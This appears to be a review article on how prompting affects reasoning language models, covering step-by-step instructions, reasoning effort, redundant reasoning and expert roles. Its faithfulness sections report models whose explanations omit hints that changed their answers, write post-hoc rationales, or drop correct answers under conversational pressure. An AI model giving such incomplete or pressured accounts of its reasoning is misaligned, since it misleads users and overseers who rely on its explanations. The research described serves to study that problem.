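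*Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (Salah and Muneer, April 2026) seems to go further and suggest that the instruction does harm. Salah and Muneer tested xAI's Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They ran each problem with and without "Solve this step by step", with the reasoning mode on and off, and at four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and at zero it always picks the most probable one.

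| Temperature | Plain prompt, reasoning on | Step-by-step prompt, reasoning on | Gain from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 21 of 39 | 21 of 39 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 | 23 of 39 | 21 of 39 | −5.2 |
| 0.7 | 23 of 39 | 20 of 39 | −7.7 |
| 1.0 | 20 of 39 | 23 of 39 | +7.7 |

Salah and Muneer conclude that the instruction interferes with the model's own reasoning at moderate temperatures, and they recommend omitting it at those temperatures. Their data are too few to support this. The model answered each problem once per condition, so the plain prompt's lead of 7.7 points amounts to three of the 39 problems. Even if the two prompts had given the same outcome on the other 36, a three-to-zero split would arise by chance a quarter of the time. At the highest temperature, the step-by-step prompt did better. Over all four temperatures, the plain prompt solved 87 of 156 and the step-by-step prompt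 85.

The experiment is much more informative about reasoning itself than about the instruction to reason. Across both prompts and all temperatures, Grok solved 23 of 312 attempts with its reasoning mode off and 172 with it on, a gain of about 48 percentage points. The instruction made no measurable difference on the same problems.

Salah and Muneer also report that the benefit of reasoning grows with temperature, from a factor of 6 at temperature 0 to 14.3 at 1.0. This increase comes mostly from dividing by a very small number, since the score without reasoning fell from 7 to 3 out of 78, while the score with reasoning rose only from 42 to 43.

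### When more reasoning helps

Even if the instruction made a reasoning model think for longer, any gain in accuracy would depend heavily on the problem.

Mei and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. From the lowest level to the highest, average accuracy rose by 10.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It hardly changed on StrategyQA, where the models already did well, and rose only a little on SimpleQA. On questions that the models got wrong at every level, their stated confidence also rose with more reasoning, by about 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

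The results for basic arithmetic are just as uneven. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 3 at its minimal and high thinking settings. One of the benchmarks, Number Cookbook, consists of elementary tasks such as adding, comparing and converting numbers. Ni separated the tasks with numbers of ordinary length from those with longer numbers.

| Test | Minimal thinking | High thinking | Change |
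|---|---|---|---|
| Number Cookbook, ordinary lengths | 92.5% | 86.4% | −6.1 |
| Number Cookbook, longer numbers | 63.4% | 85.0% | +21.6 |
| NumericBench, arithmetic | 77.0% | 77.2% | +0.2 |
| NumericBench, arithmetic within a text | 77.2% | 77.0% | −0.2 |

On Number Cookbook, the high setting used 6,247 tokens per request, 21.3 times as many as the minimal one. For longer numbers, it raised accuracy by 28.7 points on tasks that require carrying out a procedure, and by 9.3 points on tasks such as comparing two numbers or converting between formats. The theory of serial computation predicts this difference, because a longer addition has more carries to pass along. For numbers of ordinary length, the high setting lowered accuracy. Ni attributes this to errors that additional reasoning can introduce into a task the model already does well.

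At the minimal setting, the model produced no hidden reasoning, but its visible replies averaged 169 tokens, against 38 at the high setting, so it was probably writing out its reasoning in the reply. If so, the comparison is between short visible reasoning and long hidden reasoning, rather than between direct answers and reasoning.

Some of Ni's other scores look more like failures of format than of arithmetic. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems, Gemini 3 scored 26.4% at the minimal setting and 78.2% at the high one, while GPT-5.4 scored 96.8%. Gemini 3 is good enough at arithmetic that it should not fail three quarters of these grade-school problems, so its 52-point gain is poor evidence about reasoning.

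Zhai and colleagues measured how much of a finished reasoning chain the model didn't need. They collected 1,880 correct solutions to GSM8K and MATH-500 problems from four reasoning models and divided each into steps. Then they cut each chain after the first step, after the second and so on, each time making the model stop reasoning and answer. They counted everything after the earliest cut that produced the correct answer as redundant.

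By this measure, between 61% and 93% of the steps were redundant, depending on the model and benchmark. In six of the eight combinations, at least half of the solutions needed only the first step. Asked for the domain of log x², DeepSeek-R1 established the answer in the first of 86 steps, then spent much of the rest deriving it again and considering which logarithm was meant. It needed all 45 steps on a problem about converting between number bases.

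The number of reasoning steps a model needed grew quickly with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps at the easiest level of MATH-500 and 19.0 at the hardest, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking needed 1.0 and 30.5. The chains also got longer, so 46% to 85% of the steps at the hardest level were still redundant.

These percentages probably overstate the waste:

- A model may be able to solve an easy problem with no reasoning at all, in which case the first step gets credit for an answer that did not depend on it.
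- The earliest correct answer counts even if the model would have changed its mind after the next step.
- A model that is made to stop thinking may write out some working in its answer.
- When GPT-4o mini read the same shortened chains and supplied the answers, the redundant share was lower, at 31% to 60%.

The measure also requires knowing the right answer. While a model is working, neither the model nor the user can detect that the remaining steps will change nothing. Zhai and colleagues tried a rule that stopped DeepSeek-R1 once two consecutive steps ended on the same number. This removed 68% of the words, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often repeats an intermediate result before the final calculation.

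Ariel and colleagues saw a similar loss when they cut off long reasoning chains at a fixed length, and Greenblatt found that room to reason doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition problems. A chain can therefore be useful even when many of its steps are unnecessary.

Zhai and colleagues trace the excess to the reward used in training, which depends on the final answer and not on length. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p and one success is enough. The chance of success after t attempts is

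1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

With p = 0.3, the chance of at least one correct attempt is 83% after five attempts, 97% after ten and 99.9% after twenty. Another attempt always raises the chance a little, so rewarding only correctness never favors stopping. If each attempt reduced the reward by one percentage point, ten attempts would be best, because the eleventh adds only 0.8 points.

They claim to prove, using a more general version of this model, that no policy with a finite average length is optimal. The claim holds only if the language model cannot detect when it has succeeded. If it could, it would stop at its first success, after 1/p attempts on average, and always be right, as the improved policy in their own proof does. Long chains seem to come from a reward that ignores length, together with a language model that cannot reliably detect whether its answers are correct. The argument also assumes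 that further reasoning never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, which Ni's results for ordinary numbers call into question.

### What OpenAI advises, and which models always reason

Developers' advice changed along with the models. In a comparison from the first generation of reasoning models, Microsoft noted that GPT-4o often benefits from "Let's think step by step", whereas o1 and o3-mini reason through a problem without it. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for o3 and o4-mini, advises against chain-of-thought prompts because they are unnecessary for these models and can sometimes hinder performance. It also recommends trying a prompt without examples first, and making sure any examples closely match the instructions. This advice fits what Pushkin and colleagues found about distraction.

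OpenAI now files that guide under legacy material. The prompting advice in its *Using GPT-6* covers initiative, conflicting instructions, writing style, delegation and testing, but not step-by-step prompts.

The advice is different when reasoning is off. For GPT-5.4's default reasoning setting, "none", OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* recommends encouraging the model to "think" or outline its steps before it answers. The instruction can help here because the model is not already reasoning.

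That setting is disappearing from OpenAI's strongest models, according to the company's documentation:

| Reasoning can be switched off | Reasoning cannot be switched off |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |

Developers choose a level of reasoning effort instead of writing an instruction. OpenAI's current reasoning guide lists levels from "none" through "minimal", "low", "medium", "high" and "xhigh" to "max", though a model may not support all of them. Several recent models default to "medium". At every level, the model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones. OpenAI recommends "xhigh" only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit that justifies the cost and delay.

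Reasoning effort costs money because OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens as output, even though the user never sees them. A reply may use a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. If the model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, the developer can pay for a request that returns no visible answer. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first.

OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting from requests to GPT-6 models with reasoning on, so they cannot follow Salah and Muneer's advice about temperature. They can still add "Let's think step by step", but the effort level directly controls the amount of reasoning.

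## When an explanation leaves the answer unchanged or makes it worse

A reasoning model works through nearly every technical question, but the working does not always improve the answer. It can fail to help in three ways:

- The answer is settled before the explanation begins. A model can tell immediately that copper conducts heat better than stainless steel, and a paragraph about free electrons will not change its answer.
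- The explanation lacks a fact that the model does not know. To calculate the heat flow through a plate of a new alloy, the model needs the alloy's thermal conductivity. If it has never seen the value and uses that of ordinary steel, correct arithmetic will give a wrong answer.
- The explanation introduces an error. A model that would have answered the pump question directly with 4.2 kilowatts might multiply by the efficiency while explaining, and end up with 2.1.

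### Explanations written after the answer

An explanation that comes after the answer cannot change it, because most language models generate text from left to right. If the output already contains the answer "2.1 kW", the explanation that follows can only support or contradict that figure.

A reasoning prompt can lose its benefit when the model gives its answer before its reasoning. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a structured reasoning prompt called STAR stopped working when other instructions made the model state its conclusion first.

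*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared both orders in a survey experiment on affordable housing. Each model chose between options directly, then again with a rationale before or after the choice. The table gives the share of choices that matched the direct ones:

| Model | Choice first, then rationale | Rationale first, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
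| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

The survey has no correct answers, so these figures show that giving a rationale first changes choices, not that it improves them. Phi-4 also changed a fifth of its choices when it gave the rationale after choosing. The rationale cannot have caused those changes, but the request for one could have, because the model processes the whole prompt before it chooses.

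The order of answer and explanation in a reasoning model's reply can be misleading. Even if the explanation comes second, the model has already produced a hidden chain of thought that could have affected the answer.

Unlike models that write left to right, diffusion language models fill in different parts of a text in varying order. According to *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026), such a model can finalize its answer before finishing the reasoning printed above it. In a test with a marked slot for the answer, delaying when that slot was filled raised the accuracy of all three models more than an equivalent delay to part of the reasoning did.

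### Cutting the chain short and inserting mistakes

An explanation that comes before the answer can influence it, but doesn't have to. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model with eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Their truncation test had four steps:

1. The model wrote a chain of thought, typically about four sentences, and chose an answer.
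2. The experimenters cut the chain before the first sentence, after the first, after the second and so on.
3. The model answered the question again from each shortened chain.
4. The experimenters counted how often the new answer matched the original.

If the answer is the same with none of the chain as with all of it, the explanation probably did not determine it.

In a second test, the experimenters replaced one sentence of the model's working with a mistaken version and let the model continue. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied these to get 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in its working, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. On this question, the model was clearly using the written working.

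The last two columns below show how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the experimenters cut the chain or inserted the mistake:

| Benchmark | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
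| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The full chain of reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. Models that relied on the steps did not always answer better. On LogiQA, the chain changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many correct answers wrong as wrong answers right.

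Lanham and colleagues also found that on seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. On addition problems, larger models relied less on their written steps, and all models relied less on them for easier sums, because a model that can already do a sum internally has little need for written steps.

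A model may follow a bad explanation even when it doesn't need an explanation to answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on four yes-or-no tasks. When they replaced the chain of thought with "...", at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted a chain that argued for the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on one task, spotting anachronisms, even though chains of thought hardly improved average accuracy on that task.

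### Planting a hint

Another test checks whether an explanation mentions what influenced the answer. The experimenter asks a question, asks it again with a hint toward one option, and keeps the cases where the model switches to that option. If the chain of thought never mentions the hint, it has left out something that affected the answer.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In some prompts, they arranged the worked examples so that the position of the correct option followed a pattern. In others, they attributed an answer to someone with authority. The models followed these cues but gave other reasons for their answers. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* cites drops in accuracy of up to 36% when such cues point to wrong answers.

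Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hints, including a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern and information in the question's metadata. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of a complete explanation.

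Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By a simple keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final replies, so users who see only the final reply would usually not learn that the hint had influenced the answer.

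The exact percentages depend on how the researcher decides what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work, Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

An explanation can be useful even if it omits something that influenced the answer. Suppose the pump question includes a note that a colleague got 4.2 kilowatts. The note may lead the model to divide by the efficiency instead of multiplying, and the model may never mention the note, but the written calculation could still be what produced the number. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) formalizes this distinction, under which a chain can be necessary for the answer and still omit information from the prompt that mattered. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts through the chain, as a slight bias that builds up from sentence to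 sentence.

Some omissions may also be due to chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sampled many chains for each question and checked whether any of them acknowledged the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the rate for Google's gemma-3-4b-it approached 90% with 16 chains, far above its rate with one. The rates for two other models stayed below 50%, and extra chains made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern.

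### Reading the answer before any steps appear

Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model before it has written anything. Cox and colleagues did this with a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts an answer from the model's activations, the numbers inside its layers:

1. They recorded the activations at the colon that ends "Let's think step by step:".
2. They let the model reason and answer 500 training questions, then sorted the recordings by its final answer, yes or no.
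3. They averaged the recordings in each group. The difference between the two averages gave a direction from "no" to "yes".
4. On 500 new questions, they used this direction to predict the final answer from the activations at the colon.

They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

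| Task | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Probe's AUC before the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Social judgements | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

The probe predicted the answer almost perfectly on the two tasks where written steps added little. It was much less accurate on logical deduction, where the steps helped most. But it also did well on the sports questions, where the written steps raised accuracy by 9 points, so an explanation can still be useful when the model leans towards an answer early.

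Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the models reasoned, and this often reversed the answers. One model then supported its new answer with the false premise that Lionel Messi plays basketball. But the same intervention reversed few answers in a reasoning model.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy, recall-based MMLU questions, probes could read the final answer from the activations long before the text revealed it. On difficult GPQA questions, the models appeared to work out the answer as they wrote. Using a probe to decide when to stop reduced the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

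A successful probe partway through a chain does not prove that the model has settled on an answer because, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, activations also contain whatever the model is about to write. They probed Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers, just before it mentioned a wrong candidate. A probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, but a probe for the eventual answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. The pattern reversed for Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode on MMLU questions, where the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. The model, task and type of probe all differed, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

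### Why hard tasks are different

If a model cannot solve a problem within its layers, it has no correct answer before it writes the explanation, so it has to work out part of the solution in the explanation itself. This is the main reply to the claim that models merely justify answers they have already chosen, and several results support it.

The clearest evidence that a rationale can help comes from the puzzles that Han and colleagues used. Llama-3.1-8B got 17.8% right when it answered directly, which is no better than guessing, and 51.1% right after writing a rationale. Qwen3.5-4B got 98.7% right with a rationale, although a probe found no trace of the final answer before the rationale began. The probe might have missed the answer, but Llama's direct answers show the same lack of knowledge without relying on a probe.

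*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether hidden states from a run with written steps contain information that a direct attempt lacks. The experimenters copied these states, one at a time, into a run without written steps. On average, 17% of the copied states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% did in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the useful information was present at only a minority of points in the chain.

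Lanham and colleagues' results also fit this reply, since the chain changed answers most often and raised accuracy most on the algebra problems.

### When the missing piece is a fact

A chain of thought can sometimes help a model recall a fact from its training, as Calderon and colleagues found, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

The alloy example shows why more explanation does not solve the problem. Heat flow through a flat plate is

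conductivity × area × temperature difference ÷ thickness

Suppose the plate has an area of one square metre, is 10 millimetres thick and has a temperature difference of 20 degrees across it. With a conductivity of 50 watts per metre per degree, typical of carbon steel, the heat flow is 50 × 1 × 20 ÷ 0.01 = 100,000 watts. If the alloy's true conductivity is 12, the correct answer is 24,000 watts. A model that assumes the value for steel is wrong by a factor of about four, even if its steps are sound. Asking it to explain in more detail would make the answer look better supported without correcting the conductivity. The same problem arises when the model lacks the right formula.

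An early reasoning error tends to persist. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a reasoning model's first step pointed to a wrong answer, its final answer was usually wrong too, especially on harder problems.

### Tasks where explaining lowers accuracy

Psychologists have found tasks that people do worse when they put their thinking into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six of these tasks to find out whether chains of thought harm models in the same way. They expected harm in three:

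- Artificial grammar: the model sees 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and judges whether a new string follows them.
- Face recognition: the model sees a face and picks the same person from five similar faces.
- Rules with exceptions: the model learns labels for ten vehicles. One feature predicts the label 80% of the time, but only the vehicle's unique colour always does.

They did not expect harm in the other three tasks, which are detecting contradictions between statements, estimating how far to fill a cup so that it spills at a given tilt, and choosing the best of four apartments from long descriptions. The limits that hold people back in these tasks do not apply to models in the same way.

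| Task | Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | −23.1 |
| Artificial grammar | Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | −8.8 |
| Artificial grammar | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | +1.8 |
| Face recognition | Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% | −14.4 |
| Face recognition | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% | −3.0 |
| Contradictions (one set) | GPT-4o | 53.2% | 93.9% | +40.7 |
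| Contradictions (one set) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.2% | 68.2% | −5.0 |
| Apartments, clearest differences | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 95% | +14 |

In the vehicle task, GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes through the list to learn all ten labels when it answered directly, but 12.5 when it used a chain of thought. The explanations apparently led it to look for a general rule, although its prompt already contained the correct label for every vehicle it had seen.

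The paper's most quoted result is a drop of 36.3 points on the grammar task, from 94.0% for GPT-4o to 57.7% for the reasoning model o1-preview. This result comes from a subset of 440 problems on which GPT-4o scored unusually high; it scored 87.5% on the full set. It also compares two different models, so it does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The 23.1-point drop within GPT-4o is better evidence of that effect.

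In the first version of the paper, Liu and colleagues reported no negative effects on the three tasks where they expected none. In the version published in 2025, they describe the effects on those tasks as mixed, including some drops, which fits the table better.

Not every model in the experiment lost accuracy on every task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost none on the grammar task and little on the faces. All the models date from 2024, and no replication on newer ones appears to have been published, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains. The tasks also differ from most technical work because they depend on recognising a pattern that is hard to describe, whereas an engineering calculation has steps that a model can write down.

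### Accuracy that falls as reasoning gets longer

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) presents tasks on which reasoning models do worse the longer they reason, a pattern known as inverse scaling. In the simplest task, the prompt describes someone who has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are, to which the answer is always two.

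Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, or to about 80% when the distraction was Python code. The models tended to use every number in the prompt, even irrelevant ones. OpenAI's o3 had more stable accuracy, which improved with more reasoning on the code version when the experimenters controlled the amount of reasoning.

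DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70% to 30% with five distractors. That comparison ranked five replies to each question by their natural length, so the longer replies may have resulted from confusion rather than caused it. When the experimenters set the reasoning budget, R1 showed no such fall.

Gema and colleagues found no decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K and a version with irrelevant sentences added, so long reasoning does not routinely harm arithmetic. The risk is greater when a question contains misleading material, which might happen when a user pastes a whole data sheet into a technical question.

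Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, report a decline on difficult mathematics as well. They controlled the length of reasoning in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model by cutting it off or adding "Wait" to prolong it. On 60 problems from the AIME competition, accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000, a drop equivalent to about half a problem.

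They also counted how often answers switched between right and wrong. Beyond 12,000 tokens, they found 79 switches to wrong and 24 to right. A net loss of 55 correct answers among 60 problems is incompatible with a drop of 0.9 points, so these counts are not reliable evidence of how often reasoning turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Correct answers lost during reasoning

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured such losses more directly. They stopped each chain after every step, made the model answer, and checked whether it was right at any point before ending with a wrong answer:

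| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Correct at some point | Correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The models still scored 19 to 33 points higher with full reasoning than with no reasoning, so they gained far more correct answers than they lost.

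The last column probably overstates how often a model works out the correct answer and then abandons it. Each GPQA question has four options, and Qwen3's chains averaged more than 125 steps, so a model that switches between options will often land on the correct one by chance. The AIME questions require a numerical answer, which is harder to hit by chance, but there are only 30 of them. Caldarella and colleagues reply that in their tests with images, losses were more common on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the opposite of what guessing would produce. But the open-ended questions may have been harder.

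A model judge classified the errors in 4,842 of the lost answers from the image tests. Arithmetic and other calculation errors were never the most common type. More often, the tested model misread the image on a second look or drew a conclusion that did not follow. In one calculation error, a model correctly found an angle of 65°, but then continued, wrote that 2x = 23° and concluded that x = 61°.

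Reasoning can also overturn a correct first answer about everyday physics. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but sometimes made answers worse on questions involving naive physics errors or trick wording. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning was associated with failure on questions about what other people believe, and that moderate reasoning worked best.

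A model can reason correctly and still give a wrong final answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes reasoning models that reached the right answer in their reasoning but gave a different one in their reply under conversational pressure.

Zhai and colleagues' early-stopping rule lowered accuracy. Caldarella and colleagues tried a similar rule, which stops the reasoning once the answer has stayed the same for several steps, and it also lowered accuracy. In their image tests, average accuracy was 66.5% with full reasoning, 64.3% when the rule required five unchanged steps and 63.2% when it required two. The rule cut off more useful reasoning than harmful reasoning.

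## How an expert role is supposed to help, and what it does to the text

A sentence such as "You are an expert in hydraulic engineering" contains no formula and no instruction to write out steps, so if it raises accuracy, it must do so differently from a step-by-step prompt. The best argument that it can raise accuracy is based on how language models learn.

### Whose text the model continues

A base model learns from documents by many authors, who differ in what they believe and how well they know their subjects. A model that can infer what kind of person wrote a document can predict the rest of it better.

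Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 of the articles without author labels. Halfway through an article, a simple probe could identify the type of author from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average for the first type, the model's text matched that type's beliefs 89% of the time.

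GPT-3 did something similar with a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story called Pat a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects both to fall at the same rate. When the story said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and then explained why this is wrong. The model's physics was correct in both cases, but the description of Pat determined which prediction it attributed to Pat.

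An expert role applies the same idea to the model's own reply. Without a role, the model draws its answer from p(answer | question), the probability of each answer given the question. With one, it draws from p(answer | role, question). If the model's text is treated as a mixture of several types of author, this becomes

p(answer | role, question) = Σ p(type | role, question) × p(answer | type, question)

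where the sum runs over the types. The role changes how much weight each type gets, but not what each type would answer.

Suppose there are only two types of writer. Careful engineers get the pump question right 90% of the time and casual writers 50%. With equal weights, the model's accuracy is 70%. If the role raises the weight on engineers from 50% to 90%, accuracy rises to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%. The gain of 16 points is the shift in weight (0.4) times the difference in accuracy between the two types (40 points).

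The gain disappears if either factor is zero. If the model never learned the alloy's conductivity, no type of author it can imitate would give the right value, so changing the weights does not help. An expert role can only select from what the model has learned. The role also has little effect if the model already writes mostly like an engineer, since raising the engineer's weight from 90% to 95% would add only 2 points. The formula is a simplification, because a real network does not contain a list of author types, but it shows what an expert role needs to work.

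Chess offers a cleaner test of this account because players have numerical ratings and a program can evaluate every move. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. They picked positions where the model blundered at a low rating setting and found the best move at a high one. Probes could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96% accuracy at every rating. In the lowest band, the model chose the best move only 14.4% of the time, but retraining just its final layer raised this to 82.8%. The low rating therefore affected how the model used its chess knowledge much more than the knowledge itself.

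A model can also play chess below its ability when it imitates weaker players. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that strengthening a model's internal signal for player skill raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times in games that began from a random board. Users hope that an expert role will have the same effect. However, Jiao and colleagues caution that their results do not show that general language models work the same way.

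### How far a role can move a chat model

The argument applies better to base models than to the assistants most people use. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and developers then refine one of them, the Assistant, by reinforcing replies that are helpful, accurate and thoughtful. So a user who adds no role already gets answers from a character that developers have shaped for accuracy.

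Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open-weight models play 275 roles and compared the models' activations to see where this character sits among others. The roles differed mainly along a line from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to consultants, reviewers and analysts at the other. The default assistant was almost at the professional end. When told to be a researcher or a lawyer, the models typically took on the role while still describing themselves as AI.

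These distances are between activations and don't measure accuracy, but they suggest that "You are an expert analyst" moves an assistant only slightly from its default, while "You are a pirate" moves it a long way. If so, expert roles should improve accuracy slightly, and roles that imply ignorance could reduce it considerably.

### The early positive results

Three studies from 2023 did much to give expert roles a scientific basis, but each compared them with something different.

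In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write a detailed description of a suitable expert for each of 52,000 instructions, then answer the instruction in that role. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with answers given without a role. It rated the expert version better in 48.5% of cases and the plain one better in 23%.

This test measured preference, since nobody checked the answers against a key. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108. The expert descriptions contained more than a job title. For the instruction "Describe the structure of an atom", the description of the physicist already mentioned protons, neutrons, electron shells and the nuclear forces, so it could serve as an outline for the answer. When a fixed prompt only told the model to imagine being an expert, the answers averaged 109 words.

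*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) found that the method improved accuracy on reasoning benchmarks by an average of 1%, which is compatible with no effect (p = 0.21).

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, did score correctness. They tested ChatGPT on 12 benchmarks, using a short dialogue in place of a single sentence. The user told the model that it was an excellent maths teacher, for example, and the model accepted the role in a reply that the researchers had selected beforehand. Then came the question. The role beat the question alone on 10 benchmarks and "Let's think step by step" on nine. These are seven of the results:

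| Benchmark | Did the model write steps unprompted? | Question alone | Step-by-step prompt | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | No | 23.8% | 53.2% | 84.2% |
| Coin flips | No | 55.2% | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Tracking swapped objects | No | 38.7% | 73.5% | 67.7% |
| AQuA (algebra) | Yes | 53.5% | 53.9% | 63.8% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | Yes | 75.3% | 76.3% | 83.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | Yes | 74.5% | 68.8% | 77.2% |
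| GSM8K | Yes | 76.0% | 79.6% | 78.2% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that a role acts as an implicit trigger for a chain of thought. The table supports this, because the three largest gains, of 29 to 60 points, came on the three tasks where the model had not been writing steps. But this pattern also makes the gains weak evidence about the effect of expertise. In the coin task the model played the coin, and in the object task it played a recorder who would "fully record the whole process", which is close to an instruction to work step by step.

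The gains on AQuA and SVAMP are harder to dismiss, since ChatGPT already wrote out its working there. Yet other results from the same study suggest that expertise explains only part of them:

| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| Maths teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police officer | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
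| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
| Maths beginner | 45.3% | 72.9% |

The farmer role did almost as well as the mathematician role, so something other than mathematical expertise must have helped, perhaps the dialogue format or a more thorough style of reply. The two weak-student roles did worse than no role, as the conditioning account predicts.

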